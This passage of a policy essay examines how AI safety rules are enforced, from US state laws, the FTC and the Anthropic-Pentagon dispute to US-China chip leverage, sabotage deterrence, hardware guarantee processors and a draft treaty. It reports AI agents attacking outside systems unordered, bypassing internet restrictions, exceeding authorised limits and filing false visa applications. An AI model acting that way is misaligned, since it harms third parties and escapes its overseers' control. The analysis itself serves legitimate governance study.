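The California law also makes a company's own promises enforceable, since failing to follow its published safety plan is a violation. But the company writes the plan and can later withdraw a promise, provided it publishes the new version and explains the change. The plan's wording can also be disputed. In February 2026 Fortune reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own plan required. OpenAI disagreed about what the wording meant.

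The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has a similar limitation. In September 2026 one of its officials confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. The agency can demand internal documents and act against unfair or deceptive practices, so it could pursue a developer that advertises a safety test it never ran, even if no law requires the test. A first case usually ends in a binding order, and the company is fined only if it breaks that order. Companies can also reduce the risk of a case by promising less.

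| Regime | Who must comply | Main duties | Who checks | Cost of a breach | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six signatories | Four layers of control | Company teams, boards and auditors | None stated | First deadlines at the end of December |
| White House reporting order | AI companies | Report and repair incidents | Task force | None stated | Public demands on Anthropic |
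| EU AI Act | Developers offering general-purpose models in the EU | For the most powerful models: test, reduce risks, report incidents | AI Office | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; removal from the market | Requests for information |
| California's frontier AI act | Mainly large frontier developers | Publish and follow a safety plan; report incidents | State officials and attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | No known fine |
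| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Publish safety plans; report incidents within 72 hours | New state office and attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Begins January 2027 |
| FTC | Companies in general | Avoid deceptive or unfair practices | FTC | Binding order, then fines for breaking it | Inquiry under way |

Unlike nuclear regulation, these regimes don't require a developer to get a licence before it trains or releases a model. An enforcer usually has to discover a problem before acting, and by then the model may be in use. Some of the danger also appears before release. The visa applications came from a model in testing, so a check at release would have come too late. The accord explicitly covers training, which is an advantage here.

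### What Anthropic's pledge was worth

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Many people in AI safety regarded this as the strongest voluntary commitment in the industry. On 24 February 2026 a new version of the policy took effect without that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the new version Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

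Competition gives a developer a reason to make that change even if it cares as much about safety as before. Suppose a pause would save the company 10 by preventing accidents, but cost it 5 in delayed sales and 15 in customers lost to a rival that keeps going. The company would lose 20 to gain 10, so it doesn't pause. If it had a large lead, it might lose only 2 in customers, for a total of 7, and pausing would be worthwhile. The original promise was self-enforcing only when the company had a large lead, and the new policy roughly limits the promise to that situation.

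Nobody could make Anthropic keep the old pledge, and the company broke no law by dropping it. One could argue in its defence that an honest policy is better than a promise the company would abandon in a crisis. But governments and rivals that had planned around the pledge now know that a company can drop a voluntary commitment when it decides that competition has made it too burdensome.

### Pauses that no law required

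OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

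OpenAI went further in September, when it said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved outside tools, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). It also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

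Pauses in the middle of a race are evidence that competition doesn't always override safety, but they are weaker evidence that voluntary restraint will last. An agent that attacks outsiders exposes its developer to lawsuits and lost customers, so the developer has selfish reasons to stop and fix it. The companies had less reason to pause over a danger that would fall mostly on other people, or one that nobody had noticed. OpenAI also decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough to resume. Government investigations were already under way by September, so some of the restraint may have come from fear of enforcement.

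### Why a company may ask for regulation

Some developers have also asked governments to bind them. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on 9 September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Three days later, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed putting outside evaluators inside companies, coordinating the industry's pace of development, and cooperating globally. Anthropic promised to take the first step alone, and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman promised to match it. Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't needed.

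Like the nuclear operators, a developer can sincerely want a rule that it wouldn't follow alone. In the example of the pause, a regulator that also stopped the developer's rivals would reduce the developer's loss from 20 to 5, which is less than the 10 it would gain.

The same company may also have worse motives for supporting a safety rule. Suppose a required audit costs each developer 2, which a small rival can't afford, and the rival's customers are worth 5 to the large developer. If the rival closes, the large developer comes out 3 ahead, even if the audit finds nothing. The California and New York laws leave less room for this because their thresholds exempt small companies from the heaviest duties. A large developer may also favor a national rule because it might replace stricter state laws.

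A developer can ask for regulation in general without accepting any specific limit, so the details it supports are better evidence of its motives. If it mainly wants safety, it should support inspectors it doesn't choose and fines large enough to deter it, while a developer that mainly wants protection from other laws should be more interested in what the new rule would override.

### Lobbying and lawsuits

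The industry has fought individual state laws with mixed results. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill. He signed it anyway, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Companies and investors also spend on elections. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, chose the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act as its first target.

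In Utah, the White House itself lobbied against a bill that would have made large AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, had proposed it. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable. The bill had passed a state House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. Fiefia then defeated a sitting state senator in a primary by more than two to one, and he plans to bring the bill back.

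A lawsuit can weaken a law without a court ruling. xAI and the US Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, and before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with one based mainly on giving notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). It is hard to know how much the lawsuits contributed, since legislators may have wanted changes anyway. But a state that expects years of litigation against the federal government has a reason to settle even if it would win.

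### Replacing state laws with a federal one

Federal pre-emption, in which national law overrides state law, would remove many state rules at once. Congress has so far refused to enact it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. That December, Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department team to challenge such laws in court and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules could override a law like Colorado's.

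The federal government is acting against other enforcers by threatening to sue states or withhold money from them to stop them from regulating. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to pre-empt state law. Even if he is right, the threats have some effect, because a state has to spend time and money to find out.

Supporters of one national rule have reasons beyond wanting weak regulation. At a debate in December, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, complained that some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages but restrict the personal information they could use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA has also estimated that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and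 the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions.

The two sides disagree most about whether a federal rule should be a ceiling, which states can't exceed, or a floor, which they can. A House draft in June proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Fiefia and 202 other state legislators signed a letter against a three-year freeze. In July, a Republican and a Democrat introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

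The Democrats then won majorities in both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws and may proceed without her Republican co-sponsor. Trump could still veto the bill.

Enforcement is more secure under a federal floor than a federal ceiling, because a floor keeps a second enforcer in place, as in Minneapolis. If California, New York and the federal government can all enforce safety rules, a developer has to win over all three. Under a ceiling, it has to win over only the federal government, and the next president could undo the rules by not enforcing them.

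### Withholding products

Companies can also refuse to sell where they dislike the rules. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming AI models that handle both images and text in the EU, because of what it called the unpredictable European regulatory environment. In 2025 it refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Schruers warned in December that smaller companies might withdraw from American states where complying became too difficult.

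A government that threatens to shut developers out of a large market can impose more expensive rules than one with a small market, because developers have more to lose. Suppose a developer earns 20 in the EU and 1 in a small American state, and following a rule in either place costs it 5. It will accept the rule to keep selling in the EU, but not in the state. This works as long as rival developers don't all threaten to leave together.

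A regulation can be working even when a developer withholds a product. If a developer keeps a model out of Europe because it can't show that the model is safe, the rule has worked. But a developer might also withhold a model to weaken the rule, by making European customers complain to their governments, and outsiders can't tell which is happening, at least at first.

### When the government wanted fewer limits

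In 2026 the US government also put heavy pressure on Anthropic to remove limits on the use of its model, Claude. Anthropic had signed a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025 with the Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War. Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. The company argued that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that such surveillance violated fundamental rights. The department held that a supplier should not decide how the military uses what it has bought.

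In January 2026 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave him until 27 February to accept the term. Amodei refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk. Hegseth formally decided to do so on 3 March. On 6 March the department ordered that Anthropic's products be removed from its systems within 180 days.

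The government had previously reserved the label for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. The label also required military contractors to cut commercial ties with Anthropic, so the company stood to lose much more than one contract. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety* reports that Anthropic had warned of billions of dollars in lost business and damage to its reputation.

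Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause on the same day Hegseth gave it the ultimatum, but two days later it accepted a severe penalty to keep its limits on military use. It may have treated the two commitments differently because a pause would have slowed its model development while rivals advanced, whereas the military limits lost it customers without slowing development. Giving in to a public ultimatum might also have looked worse to its staff and other customers than quietly revising a policy. Like Finland in 1939, a company may also expect that giving in once would lead to further demands.

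The courts have disagreed about the punishment. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that one of the two designations was "illegal and baseless". She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given it no notice or chance to respond. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was based on a different law. The majority read that law as not requiring a bad motive. The judges accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but said the question was what the company did, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the department could reasonably fear that the model would refuse to work during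 an operation.

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the department can exclude Claude from its systems and from the work contractors do for it, but the ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

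The pressure had not made Anthropic accept the department's terms, but it may have influenced other companies. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho, reports that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems. With so many alternatives, the department could punish Anthropic without much harm to itself. The briefing also describes greater caution among contractors and a surge in public use of Claude, so refusing brought Anthropic some new customers too.

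In a separate dispute in June, the government showed how quickly it can affect sales of a model. On 12 June it placed export controls on two of Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, citing national security. Anthropic disabled both for all its customers, including Americans, according to *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June. It didn't need a frontier safety law to impose them, so the United States already has a tool that can keep a model off the market, even if Congress didn't design it for that purpose.

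A safety regulator using the same tools could also be challenged in court. Judge Lin objected that Anthropic had been penalized without notice, for bad reasons, and on the basis of a technical misunderstanding it could easily have corrected. A developer could raise the same objections to a badly prepared order to withdraw an unsafe model. Giving a company notice and hearing its side takes time, which the regulator may not have if the model is about to go on sale, so it needs access to the model well before then.

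The dispute may also make safety demands less effective. Within eight months the government had punished Anthropic for keeping limits on its model and rebuked it over a model that had done things it shouldn't. A company can satisfy both demands, because restricting military use is a different task from stopping a model from filing false visa applications. But a developer that watched the dispute has reason to wonder whether the government will next ask it to remove its own safety measures.

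## Could a dominant state hold rival states to an AI safety agreement?

The United States and China are the only two states strong enough to enforce an international AI agreement, and they are also the two it would most need to restrain. NATO could bomb the Bosnian Serbs and a regulator can fine a company, but no outside party can coerce either of these governments in a comparable way. Each would have to keep the agreement because it preferred to, or because it feared what the other would do if it didn't.

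Smaller states do have an outside enforcer, the United States. On 16 November 2026 it announced that companies would need a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with US-based firms exempt (HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*). The aim was to stop Chinese companies from using the chips in data centres abroad, but the United States could attach safety conditions to the same licences.

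A smaller state can resist a dominant state's demands if it has another chip supplier. Suppose a country would lose 10 units of value by accepting American inspectors, but only 8 by using Chinese chips instead of American ones. It will buy from China. If China also required inspections, the country would have no supplier that didn't. Pressure on smaller states therefore works much better when the two powers agree on what to demand.

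### Chips, equipment and cloud computing

Advanced chips are the most obvious source of leverage over China. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of them, and few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits.

The United States first restricted exports of advanced chips to China in 2022. By late 2026 the best chip China could buy with a licence was Nvidia's H200, a step below the company's top products, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The November rule also restricted Chinese companies from renting advanced chips remotely.

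Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026) reports that the latest restrictions have slowed some Chinese models. Smugglers also get around the controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress on 3 December that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing his company's chips. The smuggling suggests that Chinese developers still want the best American chips, but they have ordered few H200s. Alibaba says it is training its next model on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind, though he has an obvious interest in saying so.

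This kind of leverage shrinks as the target finds substitutes. If American chips are worth 40 more to China than its own, offering them could persuade it to accept a safety rule that leaves it 15 worse off. Once Chinese chips improve enough to reduce the difference to 10, the same offer fails. Restrictions slow China's developers now, but they also give its chipmakers more customers and more reason to catch up.

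The United States is also already using its leverage over chips to protect its lead. It can't threaten to withhold chips that it already refuses to sell, so it would have to offer to relax the controls in return for safety limits. Suppose China's compliance would be worth 20 to the United States, but selling the chips would reduce its lead by an amount it values at 25. The United States would then prefer to keep the controls and have no agreement. Trump has suggested allowing sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones exist, but the reports of his remarks mention no safety condition.

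Controls on chipmaking equipment need allies' cooperation. The Dutch foreign minister said that export controls were his country's decision and opposed an American bill that would tighten them, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*. An ally may accept losing sales to China for its own security, but it has less reason to accept that loss for an AI agreement it had no part in writing.

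Renting out cloud computing gives more lasting leverage than selling chips. A cloud company can cut off a customer at any time during the rental, whereas a seller can't take back a chip. Monitoring is also easier because the cloud company owns the machines. The November rule restricted remote access in advance, which gave up some of this leverage to slow China immediately.

Market access matters less, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China and have little business there. Broader trade pressure is possible, but China can retaliate by restricting rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, because it dominates their supply. The trade truce that the two countries reached in October 2025 expires on 10 January 2027. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) reports that the US accuses China of not supplying rare earths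 as promised. The US government has also warned companies that new Chinese regulations could let China seize their assets if they obey American export controls. Companies may therefore be penalized whichever government they obey.

### Deterrence by sabotage

If neither power can find an enforcer, each might restrain the other by threatening to wreck its AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes this case. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer. They argue that a state racing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, would threaten its rivals. It could dominate them if it succeeded, and everyone could suffer if it lost control of the system.

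Rivals would therefore have a strong reason to stop such a project, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think these states already have the means. A state could begin with spying and then secretly corrupt a training run. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's computers or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the building. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. But MAIM relies on the threat to destroy a project before it is finished, rather than to retaliate after an attack, so it has more in common with the attacks on Iran's enrichment plants than with nuclear deterrence.

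To make the standoff safer, they also recommend that governments explain in advance which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough to avoid false alarms. They oppose an American crash programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to build superintelligence, because China would probably respond with sabotage or a programme of its own.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold objects that a state may not know how close its rival is to superintelligence. The state could miss a breakthrough that needed few extra chips, or attack a project that was not dangerous. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), the RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr doubt that sabotage would reliably stop a rival's programme and worry that attempting it could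 lead to war.

Timing adds to the difficulty, because a threat of sabotage may become believable only when sabotage is less likely to work. Suppose a state would lose 200 if its rival gained lasting dominance, and sabotage would halve the chance of that happening. When the chance is 4%, sabotage reduces the state's expected loss by only 4, so the state will hold back if it expects to lose 20 from retaliation. When the chance reaches 30%, sabotage reduces the expected loss by 30, and the threat becomes believable. By then the rival may be nearly finished, or may have copied its model to other sites.

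In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argue that a state doesn't need perfect information about its rival, because a serious attempt would involve large data centres and many employees, which are hard to hide from spies. They add that rivals should concentrate on deterring each other from using AI to improve AI with little human involvement, and that this can work even if the limit is somewhat unclear.

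Their reply is fairly convincing for an open crash programme, but less so for gradual progress. If AI takes over a little more of a company's research each month, its rivals may never see a moment that clearly justifies an attack. Sabotage is also too dangerous a penalty for most breaches of a safety agreement. No government would risk a war because a developer had skipped a test, so the threat could back up at most a few limits on the most dangerous projects.

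### How rivals could check

A more detailed agreement would need a way to check compliance. The simplest starting point is for states to declare every large data centre, including its location, power supply and number of chips. Satellites can detect large buildings and cooling equipment, and electricity use gives a rough upper limit on how much computing a site can do. Both methods reveal much less about what the computers are doing, and a state could divide a secret project among smaller sites.

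Inspectors could also track chips from the factory. If a manufacturer records 100,000 chips and inspectors can find only 80,000, the state has to explain the other 20,000. To check a chip's location, a trusted computer could send it a coded message and measure how long it takes to answer. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that answers within two thousandths of a second is at most 300 kilometres away. This works only if nobody has copied the chip's secret key to another machine.

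Inspectors on site can answer more questions, but what they learn may help an attacker, which increases the danger that Coe and Vaynman described. A threat to sabotage data centres makes this worse, because a state that expects an attack has good reason to hide where its most important computers are. Yet Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want rivals to be both transparent and able to destroy each other's projects.

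*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes adding a second processor to each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant case. This "guarantee processor" could confirm facts about what the chip had done, such as that a training run had stayed below an agreed size, without revealing the model or its data. It could also enforce limits by blocking forbidden computations. The device would disable itself if someone tried to open it.

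Each side would have to trust that the other had not built a secret weakness into the device. Aarne and Petrie suggest adapting an existing design after international review, or designing a new one together and making each participant justify every choice. If the blocs don't trust each other enough for that, each could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock unless both processors produced the same output. Each bloc could also build the protective case for the other's chips, since it would want a case the other couldn't open.

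China has already shown this kind of suspicion. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had any back door.

Factories would need monitoring too. Aarne and Petrie propose stationing representatives of each bloc there, having someone other than the manufacturer test every guarantee processor, and closely examining perhaps one finished device in 1,000. At that rate, inspectors would have a 1% chance of examining at least one device from a compromised batch of ten, a 63% chance with a batch of 1,000, and a 95% chance with a batch of 3,000. Sampling is therefore a good defence against a secret training project, which needs many chips, but a poor one against theft of a finished model, which might need only one.

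Older chips without the device would remain in use for years, so states would have to register them and prevent stockpiling. Aarne and Petrie think an international body could put a basic version of the system in place fairly quickly, but that very high assurance would take longer. Until then, an agreement would depend heavily on ordinary inspections and spies.

### The advantage of defecting first

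Even with good inspections, a state might openly break the agreement and race. Aarne and Petrie's stability argument concerns how much the state would gain by doing so. The best agreement is the one that gives the first defector the smallest increase in its chance of winning.

An invented example shows why. Suppose that winning the race is worth 100 and losing is worth 0, and that racing carries a 30% risk of a disaster that leaves both states with nothing. Racing is then worth 70 multiplied by a state's chance of winning, so two equal states that race from the start get 35 each. If keeping an agreement gives each state 45, both prefer it to racing. But each also has to consider what it would gain by leaving first and lose by leaving second.

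| First defector's chance of winning | Worth to the first defector | Worth to the other state | How sure a state must be that the other will comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 38.5 | 31.5 | 35% |
| 60% | 42 | 28 | 70% |
| 70% | 49 | 21 | It defects anyway |

If defecting first raises a state's chance only from 50% to 55%, the state can keep the agreement even if it thinks the other will probably cheat. At 60%, neither state gains by breaking an agreement it expects to last, but moderate suspicion is enough to make each want to leave first. At 70%, a state does better by defecting even if it fully trusts the other.

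Fast detection reduces the first defector's advantage, because the other state can resume development sooner. Hardware can also help if the guarantee processor blocks forbidden training, because a defector must then break the protections on thousands of chips before it can start racing. If the processor only verifies what a chip has done, the defector can start the same day. But hardware that blocks training would also restrain the state that had kept its word, so the agreement needs a quick and reliable way to release that state from the limits.

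Stricter limits don't always make an agreement more stable. If two states stop training large models but keep building data centres, the one that leaves first can use all of its new computing power at once. A pause may then become more fragile every year, unless it also limits the number of chips.

The example assumes equal rivals. Suppose instead that the United States has a 70% chance of winning a race. Racing is then worth 49 to the United States and 21 to China, so the United States would reject an agreement that gave it 45. An agreement worth 55 to the United States and 35 to China would be better for both. As in the bargaining model, a lasting agreement has to reflect the balance of power, so it might have to leave the leading state some of its lead. China might refuse such an agreement if it expected to catch up.

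### The MIRI draft

The most ambitious detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. In November 2025 it published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China.

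Members of MIRI's proposed coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations and monitor those above 10^22. The 10^24 limit is a tenth of the threshold at which the EU presumes that a model needs its strictest safety duties, so the treaty would ban training models smaller than many that companies already sell. Members would also ban some AI research and move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into monitored sites. Running at 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations but about 18 days to reach 10^22, so small groups of chips could still be useful for forbidden experiments.

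The enforcement clauses go much further than those of most arms control treaties. If a member had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, it could take "protective actions" to stop them. These range from trade restrictions and sanctions to cyberattacks and, at the extreme, military force against AI facilities. The actions would have to be necessary and proportionate, and would have to end once the dangerous activity had verifiably stopped. Members could also take them against countries that had never joined.

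MIRI has a reason to include states that don't join. If a single successful project could endanger everyone, a treaty that binds only willing states leaves the danger in place. It may also give a holdout a better chance of winning the AI race, since its strongest competitors have stopped. A coalition that controlled the supply of chips could often deal with holdouts by refusing to sell them any, which is far less dangerous than bombing a data centre.

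But a country that never signed hasn't broken a promise, and the UN Charter generally forbids the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. Coalition members could disagree about what counts as credible evidence, or use the clause as a pretext against an enemy. A threatened government might hide its project underground, as Iran did with its plant at Fordow. A threat of force against a country with nuclear weapons would be hard to believe, so the clause would most affect weaker states, which are less able to build superintelligence anyway.

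The case for compelling outsiders is strongest if both the United States and China belong to the coalition. Together, they could cut off most of the chips and cloud computing that an outsider would need. A coalition led by only one of them would have to threaten its main rival, which would bring back the dangers of sabotage. MIRI acknowledges that governments don't yet have the political will for such a treaty.

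### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and China have so far agreed mainly to talk. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents during that month's talks in New York, but that the talks left out chip controls.

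After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. The next exchange in the dialogue was to take place by November. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count and what the two sides would tell each other. The Chinese foreign ministry described the outcome in similar terms but called it the China-US AI Dialogue.

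The channel could still prevent a serious mistake. OpenAI's agents have broken into outside systems, including an Australian government data portal, without anyone ordering them to. If American agents did the same to Chinese infrastructure, China would have to decide whether it was under attack. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how one government could assure the other that such an incident was not an attack. The accident would be even easier to mistake for an attack if the rivals were also threatening to sabotage each other's data centres.

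Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He thinks how long the channel lasts depends on how well it protects sensitive information.

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place, because neither government appears to have announced by early December that it had. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported Xi as saying that the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control. But the formal dialogue was apparently a separate meeting. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that it would take place on 27 November, and on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*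 (2026) still described it as due that month.

Bessent said on 20 November that the two leaders had agreed in Shenzhen that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding may be easy to keep because it requires neither military to give up much that it wants. It also leaves open what a "major" operation is and whether a person who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds counts as involved.

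A broader agreement looks distant. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the current relationship allows. He notes that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future.

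### When the enforcer is also a competitor

A state that polices its rivals while racing against them has two reasons for every demand it makes. If the United States asks China to delay a dangerous model, the delay may reduce the risk of an accident, but it also protects the American lead. China can't easily tell which reason matters more to the United States. The United States would have the same difficulty judging Chinese demands.

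American officials have offered some reassurance. Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, said in December that the United States was not seeking the "strangulation of China", but he insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Bessent has said American developers must keep their technological lead. If the chip controls are meant to preserve that lead, China has little reason to think safer behaviour would end them.

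The United States also accepts few limits on itself. Its main domestic safety agreement is voluntary, and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that dialogue with China must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The US record on assurances is also mixed, since the country left the Iranian nuclear deal while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying.

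Distrust of this kind can prevent an agreement that both sides would otherwise want. Suppose a safety limit would bring China 15 units of benefit by preventing accidents and do it 10 units of harm by slowing its progress. China should accept, since it would gain 5 overall. But if it thinks there is a 40% chance that the United States will secretly ignore the limit, and this would do China another 20 units of harm, the agreement's expected value is −3 and China refuses. If inspections of American data centres reduced that chance to 10%, the expected value would be 3 and China would accept.

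The dominant state therefore has a selfish reason to let its rivals inspect it. It could also give up sole control over the rules. Under one arrangement that Aarne and Petrie consider, chips would accept new rules only if several states consented, and would fall back on an agreed baseline if those states couldn't agree. This would stop the United States from unilaterally tightening the limits on China, but it would also let either state block an urgent rule. Aarne and Petrie warn that a bloc able to exploit a flaw in the guarantee processors could use it to restrict the other bloc's chips in unexpected ways.

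A rival's ability to retaliate can restrain an enforcer too. China's control of rare earths gives the United States a reason not to abuse its control of chips, as long as each can still hurt the other by withholding supplies. If they become independent of each other, both will have less to lose by breaking an agreement.

The United States could also move first by putting binding limits on its own developers and letting Chinese or neutral experts check compliance. This would be more convincing than a speech, but China might accept the advantage and offer nothing in return. As in Gaza, small steps would limit the loss. The United States could, for example, open one data centre to inspection for a few months and continue only if China did the same.
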